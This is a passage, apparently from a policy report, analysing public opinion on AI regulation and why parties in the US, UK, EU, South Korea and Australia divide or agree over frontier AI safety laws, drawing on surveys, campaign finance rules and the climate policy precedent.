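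The recommendation goes further than the survey question, which mentioned neither AI nor technology owners. In the same survey, 44% of Reform voters and 3% of Greens had a favourable view of Elon Musk, probably the technology billionaire Britons know best. Many Reform voters may resent billionaires in general but like the one who builds frontier AI. The message could still work, but it would need to be tested with wording that mentions AI.

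A question specifically about AI companies produced a bigger majority. Diffusion asked whether the companies could manage safety voluntarily or the government should have powers to investigate, audit and halt risky systems. Respondents favoured government powers by 78% to 10%. Yet 80% also distrusted the government's ability to control AI, so some may doubt that a new law would help.

### Continental Europe

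An article in the centre-left magazine Social Europe argues that geography matters more than ideology in shaping views of AI. It discusses a survey by the polling company Mandate of nearly 14,000 people in the United States, Britain and seven countries in continental Europe. Half of Americans and 46% of Britons thought AI was already having negative effects on society, compared with 35% on the continent. As many as 57% of progressive voters in the United States and Britain considered it harmful, while comparable voters in Hungary, Poland and Spain were mostly positive or neutral.

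If left-wing hostility to AI is mainly British and American, Democratic politicians have a kind of support that many European social democrats lack. But the article is an opinion piece urging European progressives not to import a culture war, and it gives neither the survey's exact questions nor its dates. Also, between 41% and 45% of respondents in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary were neutral or said they didn't know, so parties there may still be able to influence them.

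Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked more directly about regulation. Their survey, which the company Dynata ran in December 2025, covered 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Respondents rated their agreement that "AI requires regulation" from 1 to 7. The average was 5.5 in Britain, 5.4 in the United States and 5.3 in Germany, the only EU country in the study. Left–right ideology made no significant difference to the ratings.

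It is easy to agree that AI needs regulation, so Lundgren and Tallberg also made people choose. Each respondent saw nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. The proposals varied at random in three ways: whether they aimed to strengthen people's safety or technological innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote the rules, and whether the rules were national or international. For each feature, the researchers calculated what they call a marginal mean:

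MM = E[Y | the proposal has that feature]

MM is the share of proposals with a given feature that respondents chose. It was about 12 percentage points higher for safety than for innovation, roughly 56% against 44%. This gap slightly understates the preference for safety, because both proposals in a pair had the same aim about 43% of the time. When the aims differed, respondents must have chosen safety in about 60% of cases, which is a clear preference, and innovation in the other 40%.

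Lundgren and Tallberg predicted that left-leaning respondents would support government rules more strongly than right-leaning ones would. They found no such difference, and ideology did not affect the choice between safety and innovation either. They measured ideology with three questions about income equality, public ownership and the government's responsibilities. Those questions would not measure other things that separate American parties, such as attitudes to China or loyalty to Trump, so this result is compatible with the party gap in the AP-NORC poll.

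The researchers also compared "elites", defined as people with a high level of education, a high income and a managerial or professional job, with everyone else. Elites preferred safety to innovation less strongly than others did, and preferred government to company control more strongly. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. Politicians and senior officials mostly come from this group, which may be one small reason why governments of every party talk so much about innovation.

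Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, which surveyed 25 countries in spring 2025, found that more people trusted their own country and the EU to regulate AI than trusted the United States or China. European politicians can therefore present AI rules as a way to depend less on the United States.

### Whether extinction warnings crowd out other concerns

Hoes and Gilardi tested whether warnings of an AI catastrophe distract people from AI's present harms, in three experiments with 10,800 American and British participants. They randomly assigned participants to read news headlines saying that AI could cause a catastrophe, headlines about current problems such as bias and misinformation, or headlines about AI's benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which had worried them more to begin with.

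Because the researchers assigned the headlines at random, the difference in worry almost certainly came from the headlines. The experiments can't show what happens after years of such coverage, or whether a newspaper that runs a story about superintelligence drops one about hiring software.

Worry doesn't necessarily make people act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which messages might persuade people to sign a petition or contact a representative. Some of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that wants the public to pressure politicians over AI. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans four messages at a time from a set of 18 and asked which were the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last of six themes overall.

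This method ranks messages, so one can come last and still persuade some people. The test also took place 11 months before the alarm of September 2026, after which extinction may have seemed less abstract. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did only moderately well overall but appealed more to Trump's voters, which gives some support to campaigners who present AI to Republicans as a security issue.

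Together with Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, the test suggests that warnings about extinction do little harm to other causes but may be a weak way to start a mass movement. ControlAI's campaign in the British Parliament shows that such warnings can still persuade politicians, because an adviser has time to explain the argument to one person at a time.

### A reported fall in concern

Some campaigners believe public concern about losing control of AI has collapsed. They cite a fall from 67% to 36% in two years and attribute these figures to the Seismic Foundation.

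Seismic's own researchers, Trippenbach and colleagues, describe the trend differently. They write that concern about loss of control was "holding steady", with around 60% of people concerned in various polls, including Seismic's. They found a mixed picture on AI harms in general, with concern falling in some polls. Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025. A single survey can't show a two-year fall unless it is compared with an earlier one that asked the same question. Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), which announced the results, described concern about AI as close to breaking into the mainstream, which is hard to reconcile with a collapse.

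A change in how pollsters count the answers could easily produce a false fall of this size. In the summer of 2025, the polling company Verasight asked 1,509 American adults how concerned they were about "AI dominating humans". Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* reports that 69% were concerned, but this includes the 28% who were only "somewhat" concerned. Counting only those who were "very" or "extremely" concerned gives 41%. Comparing the first figure from one year with the second from another would show a large fall even if nobody had changed their mind. There is no proof that this explains the reported fall from 67% to 36%, but that fall is not reliable enough to use.

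Later polls are further evidence against a lasting collapse. In June 2026, several countries were surveyed by Public First, a polling company unconnected to the American political network of the same name. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports that loss of human control was among the most common concerns.

### Why popular rules may not win votes

Politicians can ignore a very popular policy if few people base their vote on it. Political scientists call an issue's importance to voters, relative to other issues, its salience. In Seismic's 2025 survey, people ranked AI as a lesser problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Even in the American midterms, voters named other issues as important to their vote more often than they named AI.

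Suppose 86% of voters want safety standards, and 2% of those voters would reject a candidate for opposing them. If half of that 2% would never have supported the candidate, the candidate loses less than 1% of the vote by opposing the standards. That could decide a close race, but a candidate might expect to gain more votes from a large donor's advertising. The 2% is invented, but the same reasoning applies to any small percentage.

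A Republican who wants AI rules usually has other reasons to vote Republican, such as taxes or immigration. Voting for the rules would mean voting against those other preferences. British and German voters have more parties to choose from, but they still need to know that the parties differ on AI before they can vote on it.

Support for rules in general also leaves politicians free to choose weak ones. Few voters will read a bill closely enough to notice that its fines are trivial, as they are in South Korea, or that it covers hardly any models, but companies and campaign groups will. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when the public pays little attention to an issue, organised interests and institutions usually decide the outcome. This would help explain why American voters can agree on safety standards for years without getting a federal law.

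However, supporters of AI regulation may be as committed as its opponents, at least in Britain. In Diffusion's British survey, more than half of the people in two groups that strongly favour regulation had signed a petition in the past year. In the only group that leaned towards innovation, 45% had taken no political action.

Public attention to an issue can also change much faster than opinion about it. Trippenbach and colleagues found that internet searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the experts' statement on extinction and the Bletchley summit. Searches rose only in late August 2025, when newspapers reported that a teenager had died by suicide after confiding in a chatbot.

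## Why the American pattern may or may not appear elsewhere

Americans, Britons and Germans give pollsters similar answers about AI rules. But only the United States has one main party that demands binding rules on frontier AI and another that mostly resists them, so public opinion alone can't explain the difference. Other possible explanations are the number of parties, who held office when the issue arose, campaign finance rules, whether frontier AI companies are based in the country, and how the country has regulated business in the past.

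The table codes these factors for five political systems. It treats 2023 as the year the issue arrived.

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union | South Korea | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | Two | Several, usually one in government | Many, with a new majority for each law | Two large, several small | Two large blocs, Greens and independents |
| In office in 2023 | Democratic president, divided Congress | Conservatives | No single party | Conservative president, opposition-run Assembly | Labor |
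| Campaign money | Unlimited independent spending | Limits on spending but not on donations | Differs by country | Limits on spending, no company donations | No national limits before a 2025 law |
| Frontier companies | Most of the leading ones | Much of Google DeepMind | None at the frontier | National developers, none at the frontier | None |
| Attitudes to regulation | Voters want AI rules, parties differ over regulating business | Voters want AI rules, governments prefer existing regulators | Long habit of regulating products | Long habit of steering industry | Both main parties willing to restrict social media |
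| Who took up existential risk | Politicians in both parties, now mostly Democrats | A Conservative government, then a Labour one | No party; experts wrote loss of control into the code of practice | No major party | No major party |

### Party systems and timing

A two-party system may deepen a division over AI, but something else has to start it. In such a system, each party can gain by opposing whatever the other becomes known for, because unhappy voters have only one realistic alternative. Parties should therefore divide more sharply over AI where two of them dominate than where coalitions share the credit for a law. The United States and the EU fit this prediction. South Korea doesn't, since its two main parties passed the AI Basic Act almost unanimously while they were fighting over the removal of a president. The two American parties also cooperated on AI in 2023.

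The party in office when an issue arrives gets to define it, and the opposition can then define itself against that party. This is roughly what happened with Biden's executive order, which Republicans promised to repeal less than nine months after he signed it. The pattern did not hold in Britain, where Labour complained in opposition that Sunak's promises on AI were too weak, then kept his AI Safety Institute once in government. By July 2026, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted, Burnham was inheriting three years of work on AI by governments of both parties.

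The United States and the United Kingdom most likely differ because Biden imposed duties on companies through an executive order that also advanced Democratic social aims, whereas Sunak imposed no duties for Labour to repeal.

Holding office may also affect a party's tone. Chueri and Törnberg found that governing parties were friendlier to AI than opposition parties of the same family. If holding office causes this difference, Democrats would probably soften their demands if they won the presidency in 2028. If they won and didn't soften them, ideology or their own voters probably matter more than holding office.

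### Election money outside the United States

A politician who expects an industry to spend millions against him has a reason to adopt its views. If this is what divides parties on AI safety, they should be further apart in countries where outside groups can spend freely than in countries where the law prevents this.

American super PACs spent more than $70 million on AI in the 2026 midterms. The nearest British equivalent is a "non-party campaigner", such as a charity, union or company that tries to influence an election without standing candidates. These groups' spending is limited for the 365 days before polling day, according to the Institute for Government's *How is election spending regulated in the UK?* A registered group can spend about £587,000 in England, according to *New spending limits for non-party campaigners* by the law firm Bates Wells. The limit falls to £58,654 if the group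 promotes one party, and a group can spend no more than £17,533 in any one constituency, according to the law firm Stone King (2024).

Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores in a single House primary, several hundred times the British constituency spending limit. A foreign organisation can spend only £700 on a British campaign, and British broadcasters cannot sell political advertising. British parties also choose their own candidates, so such a group has no public primary to influence.

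The parties have much higher spending limits than outside groups. The Institute for Government calculates that a party contesting every seat in Great Britain can spend just over £34 million nationally, plus roughly £17,000 to £20,500 per candidate in the final weeks of the campaign. In 2023 the government raised the national limit by 80%, and the parties then spent a record £94 million in the 2024 election (Spotlight on Corruption, *Spending limits explainer*, 2026).

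Britain regulates donations much more loosely, with no general cap. *Donations cap time?* (Geoghegan, 2026) reports that parties received a record £87 million in the third quarter of 2026. Two cryptocurrency billionaires, Christopher Harborne and Ben Delo, gave £36 million each to Reform UK. Labour and the Conservatives together raised less than £7 million from private donors.

Each of those two gifts is larger than the national spending limit for a whole general election. Reform can still use the money, because the limit covers only the year before polling day and excludes party staff costs. An AI billionaire who wanted influence in Britain would therefore do better to support a party for several years than to buy advertisements in one race. *Money out of politics*, by the centre-left think tank IPPR, argues that relying on a few very large donors makes British politics look more American.

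There is no sign that either gift to Reform had anything to do with AI. Delo has helped fund the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, so technology donors do not always oppose AI safety. The only AI-related company in Geoghegan's account is Palantir, which makes defence software and gave Reform £18,000 in sponsorship.

The government is tightening these rules through the Representation of the People Bill. MHCLG's *Protecting UK democracy from hostile actors and foreign interference* (2026) lists a £100,000 annual cap on donations from voters who live abroad, a ban on cryptocurrency donations, and a rule that companies can't give more than their post-tax profits. Ministers also asked the Electoral Commission to review spending limits. But a rich person who lives in Britain could still give any amount. 33 MPs had signed a motion calling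 for a cap on individual donations (UK Parliament's *Political donations and campaign finance regulation*). According to Picton and Hawley's *Loose ends* (2026), peers were still examining the bill in late November, and the Electoral Commission wanted stronger rules on political finance.

Campaign finance rules vary across other countries. France and South Korea limit campaign spending and ban company donations, while Germany does neither. Australia had no national limits until its Parliament passed some in February 2025, and those did not apply to that year's election. Google and Meta stopped selling political advertisements in the EU in 2025, ahead of new transparency rules. Their withdrawal removed one of the easiest ways for outside groups to reach voters there.

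The money explanation fits Australia and Germany poorly. Neither country limited election spending, yet no AI company tried anything like Leading the Future there, and their main parties have not divided over frontier AI. The explanation also fits the American timing poorly, because the super PACs appeared after Trump had cancelled Biden's order and House Republicans had voted to block state laws. Money probably did not start the American division, though it may still make it harder for a politician to change sides.

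### Where the companies are

A law on frontier AI places the heaviest burden on the country where the developers have their offices, staff and shareholders, and the staff and shareholders will lobby and donate to stop it or to get it passed. Elsewhere, companies can put pressure on a government more simply by withholding their models. Open conflict is therefore likely in the United States, and caution is likely in countries that depend on these companies' models, whichever party governs them.

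On 6 December 2026, Jonathan Reynolds, Britain's business secretary, rejected a British law on frontier AI and said that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could’*). He told the BBC that Britain risked losing access to frontier models if it legislated. He also said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

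Officials had a related worry that a new regulator could cause the AI Security Institute to lose its early access to American tools, according to a Guardian report that Constantin cites. If they are right, seeking a legal right to look for danger could reduce Britain's ability to detect it. Liam Byrne, a Labour MP like Reynolds, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. This is a disagreement within one party about how much leverage Britain has, which is roughly what the explanation predicts.

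The EU is the main exception, because it has binding rules despite having no frontier companies. Its market of about 450 million people is probably too valuable for most developers to leave, while Britain's is much smaller and Australia's smaller again. Dependence on foreign developers is therefore a good explanation for why governments of different parties in smaller countries avoid strict laws, but it does little to explain which politicians will fear losing control of AI.

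### Older attitudes to regulation

Parties may apply their existing beliefs about business to a new industry. NatCen's British Social Attitudes report cites research showing that political beliefs influence how people judge the risks of technologies such as nuclear power and genetic engineering. It also cites a 2023 study suggesting that ideology shapes support for AI regulation more than self-interest does. If so, the left would favor AI rules and the right would resist them in every country, with less conflict where both sides are used to regulation.

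The direction is right for the United States. The EU's long practice of regulating products also helps explain why most of its parties accepted the AI Act. But voters' attitudes don't vary enough to explain the difference between countries, since Lundgren and Tallberg found almost equal support for AI regulation in Britain and the United States.

Australia also shows that politicians who are willing to regulate technology companies won't necessarily regulate frontier AI. Both main parties voted in 2024 to ban children under 16 from social media, but the Labor government dropped its guardrails for advanced AI the next year.

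### What five cases cannot establish

Even if each of the five factors were a simple yes or no, they could combine in 32 ways, and the table has only five cases. No two cases differ in just one factor, so the table can't isolate the effect of any single factor. Only the United States has clearly sorted parties, so anything else peculiar to it, including Trump's personal hold on his party, fits the evidence equally well as an explanation.

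British policy is also partly a result of American policy, since Reynolds worries about losing access to American models, so the two countries aren't independent cases. Outcomes are hard to compare too, because American politicians have fought over laws while British and Australian MPs have mostly made speeches.

Comparing the United States with itself over time is more informative than comparing it with other countries. Between 2023 and 2026 the country kept its two parties, its campaign finance law and its AI companies, so none of these alone can explain why the parties moved apart. During that period the president's position changed, states passed laws that politicians had to defend or attack, and donors later took an interest. Britain changed its governing party in the same period, but had no binding law for the parties to fight over.

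Most plausibly, a partisan division can start when a leader takes a side and a law forces others to respond, and a two-party system and unlimited political spending then make it hard to reverse. This judgment is based on two countries over three years, and a single British vote on a frontier AI bill could undermine it.

### Why other countries might follow

Left-wing and right-wing parties disagree about regulating business in most democracies, so they could divide over AI without any American influence. When the British Greens discussed AI in their 2024 manifesto, they focused mostly on present harms. They later responded to warnings of extinction with a five-point plan that includes a worldwide body to regulate AI development (Radio Royal's *Greens propose AI crackdown in new policy push after existential warnings*). LabourList's *The first AI culture war is here* (2025) warned that the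 Conservatives or Reform could benefit if voters came to see a choice between deregulating for growth and regulating to protect artists.

Against this argument, centre-left parties in government have mostly put growth first, and people on the right can dislike regulation without denying the danger. When the Conservative Lord Fairfax asked ministers to protect humanity from superintelligence, another Conservative, Lord Colgrain, thanked him for a "very important debate" (Parallel Parliament). Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP and now a peer, leads the ControlAI campaign that recruits such politicians (Fortune (2026)).

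American media could spread the division too, especially in English. Social Europe warns the European left against importing a culture war in which "the left owns the fear and the right owns the future". American donors could also pay for think tanks and online media abroad, which election law barely regulates. But the division needs a local grievance to become important. In the survey Social Europe discusses, 63% of Americans said a data centre next door would be bad news, and the European figures were between a third and a half as high. American news can reach other countries without American party labels. The alarm of September 2026, for example, began at an American company and pushed Burnham towards an international agreement.

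Washington can apply pressure more directly, through tariffs or by cutting off models. A right-wing party might then offer to cooperate with Trump while its opponents promised independence. So far the pressure has instead made Labour's policy look more like the Conservatives', because it falls on whoever governs. It can also backfire. Manthorpe describes a "major panic" after the order that cut off Fable among AI thinkers outside the United States, who urged their governments to act.

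Right-wing parties may also copy American positions because they admire Trump. UnHerd (2025) reported that in September 2025 Reform UK was following his administration's example by looking beyond career politicians for future ministers. This is only a hint that the party might also copy his AI policy. It would first have to choose which Americans to follow, since David Sacks wants light rules and Steve Bannon attacks the AI companies. Imitating Trump could also hurt a party at the polls. Conservative parties in Canada and Australia lost elections in April and May 2025 after their opponents compared them to Trump, although both had other problems.

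Shared ideology seems the most likely of these to divide parties abroad, because a government's proposal of a law would be enough to start the division, without any American donor, broadcaster or president.

### The climate comparison

British and American parties have diverged before over climate change, a danger that scientists raised first. In 2006 David Cameron, then the Conservative opposition leader, joined environmental campaigners in asking the Labour government for a climate law. Labour introduced one, and the House of Commons passed it in October 2008 by 463 votes to 3. The Climate Change Act required Britain to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 80% from 1990 levels by 2050. It made ministers set emissions limits for each five-year period and created an independent committee to advise them and report on progress. In 2019 Theresa May's Conservative government raised the target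 to net zero, and no MP forced a vote.

The American parties were closer on climate policy in 2008 than they later became. John McCain, the Republican presidential candidate that year, wanted to limit emissions and let companies trade permits. In 2009 only eight House Republicans voted for a bill that would have done this, and the Senate never voted on it. Bob Inglis, a conservative Republican who favoured a carbon tax, lost his primary the next year. Meanwhile, groups with fossil fuel money were asking candidates to sign pledges against climate taxes.

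The British agreement lasted about 15 years. Energy prices rose sharply after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and by then climate policy was affecting people's cars and boilers. In 2023 Sunak delayed the ban on new petrol cars. Kemi Badenoch said in March 2025 that Britain could not reach net zero by 2050 without lowering living standards or going bankrupt, and that October she promised to repeal the Act. Reform UK, which was taking votes from her party, already opposed net zero.

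Parties evidently find it easy to agree on a distant target and harder once voters are paying for it. British agreement on AI has so far covered tests and summits, which cost voters little. It might break down in the same way if a law led companies to withhold popular models and Reform blamed the government. Badenoch already argues that heavy AI regulation drives business away, much as she argues that net zero does by making energy expensive.

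The AI agreement also has less legal protection than the climate one had. Parliament would have to repeal legislation to abolish the Climate Change Committee, while a minister could close the AI Security Institute or change its purpose without a vote. On the other hand, 15 years is a long time in AI, and an agreement that lasted half as long might cover the years in which companies first build systems that people can't control.

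The comparison with climate policy fails in several ways. Climate policy changes how millions of households heat their homes and travel, whereas a frontier AI law would place duties on a few companies, most of them foreign. Governments can measure emissions against a target, but nobody has a comparable measure of how close people are to losing control of AI. Climate damage builds up over decades, while one serious AI accident could change opinion within days. Such an accident might restore agreement between the parties or start a fight over whom to blame.

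### Whether partisanship harms AI safety

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones explained why policy on many subjects hardly changes for years and then changes very fast. Most of the time, they argued, a small group of officials, legislators and interest groups controls policy on each subject. The group keeps control as long as most people accept its description of the issue and a friendly institution makes the decisions. Opponents can break this control by describing the issue differently or taking it to another institution, such as a court or a state legislature. Their success attracts attention, which brings in more people, who attract more attention, until presidents and party leaders take over from the specialists.

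American nuclear power is one of their main examples. In the 1950s a federal agency, a congressional committee and the industry presented it as cheap, modern energy. Critics later presented it as dangerous and won support from courts and state regulators. By the end of the 1970s, utilities had stopped ordering new reactors.

The debate over AI in the United States has followed a similar course, moving from closed Senate forums in 2023 to state legislatures, super PACs and the president. In Britain a small circle of officials, advisers and ministers still handles most AI policy, though party leaders have become more involved since September 2026. Baumgartner and Jones explain why policy sometimes changes suddenly, but they don't claim that parties must take opposite sides once an issue leaves the experts. A rush of attention can also produce a law that nearly everyone supports.

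People who want AI safety laws disagree about how much to fear party conflict, and some think it could be disastrous. If opposing AI safety became part of a party's identity, its politicians would resist measures they might otherwise have accepted. In the US Senate, where most bills need 60 votes, such resistance usually means deadlock. People with this concern would rather have experts settle technical standards before the parties become interested, and keep AI safety separate from older disputes about race, gender and big government.

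Others reply that if both parties find an idea agreeable, both can ignore it. A party that cares about an issue gives it staff, money and committee hearings, and can pass a law when it wins, as Democrats did in California, New York and Illinois.

Each side can cite the Inflation Reduction Act, the climate law that Democrats passed in 2022 without a single Republican vote. It was the largest American investment in clean energy, and Democrats passed it through a budget procedure that avoids the Senate's 60-vote rule. Three years later, Republicans cut short many of its tax credits in the tax and spending bill from which the Senate had removed the moratorium on state AI laws. The budget procedure is only for taxes and spending, so Democrats could not easily use it for AI safety standards.

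A rough calculation helps to show what the dispute turns on. Suppose that without rules there is a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe each year, which makes about 14.9% over eight years. A strict law might remove the danger entirely, but only during the four years when its supporters are in power:

1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 7.8%

A weaker law that both parties keep for all eight years, and that halves the annual danger, does about equally well:

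1 − 0.99⁸ ≈ 7.7%

The numbers are made up, but they show that protection for half the time is worth a lot if the danger is spread evenly over time, and much less if the dangerous systems arrive while the other party governs. Partisanship also does more harm if it leads that party to remove safeguards it would otherwise have kept. The case for accepting a party fight is stronger for anyone who thinks the two parties would only ever agree on something trivial.

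Some campaigners want to avoid the choice by looking for a sympathetic president. Herd's *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* recommends electing someone "from either party" who shares the concern. Herd expects candidates to sound cautious about AI in the general election whatever they believe, so the primaries would decide whether a sincere one wins. One reader objected that voters care too little about AI for it to decide many primaries. Herd agreed that most people did not care much yet, but thought this could change quickly. A president could also issue executive orders without Congress, though the next one could cancel them, as Trump did with Biden's.

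Deadlock is less of a worry under a British majority government, and party competition can even help produce a law. David Cameron wanted the Conservatives to look greener than Labour, and Labour did not want to be outdone. As a result, the Climate Change Act was stronger than the bill ministers had first proposed, which aimed for a 60% cut in emissions.
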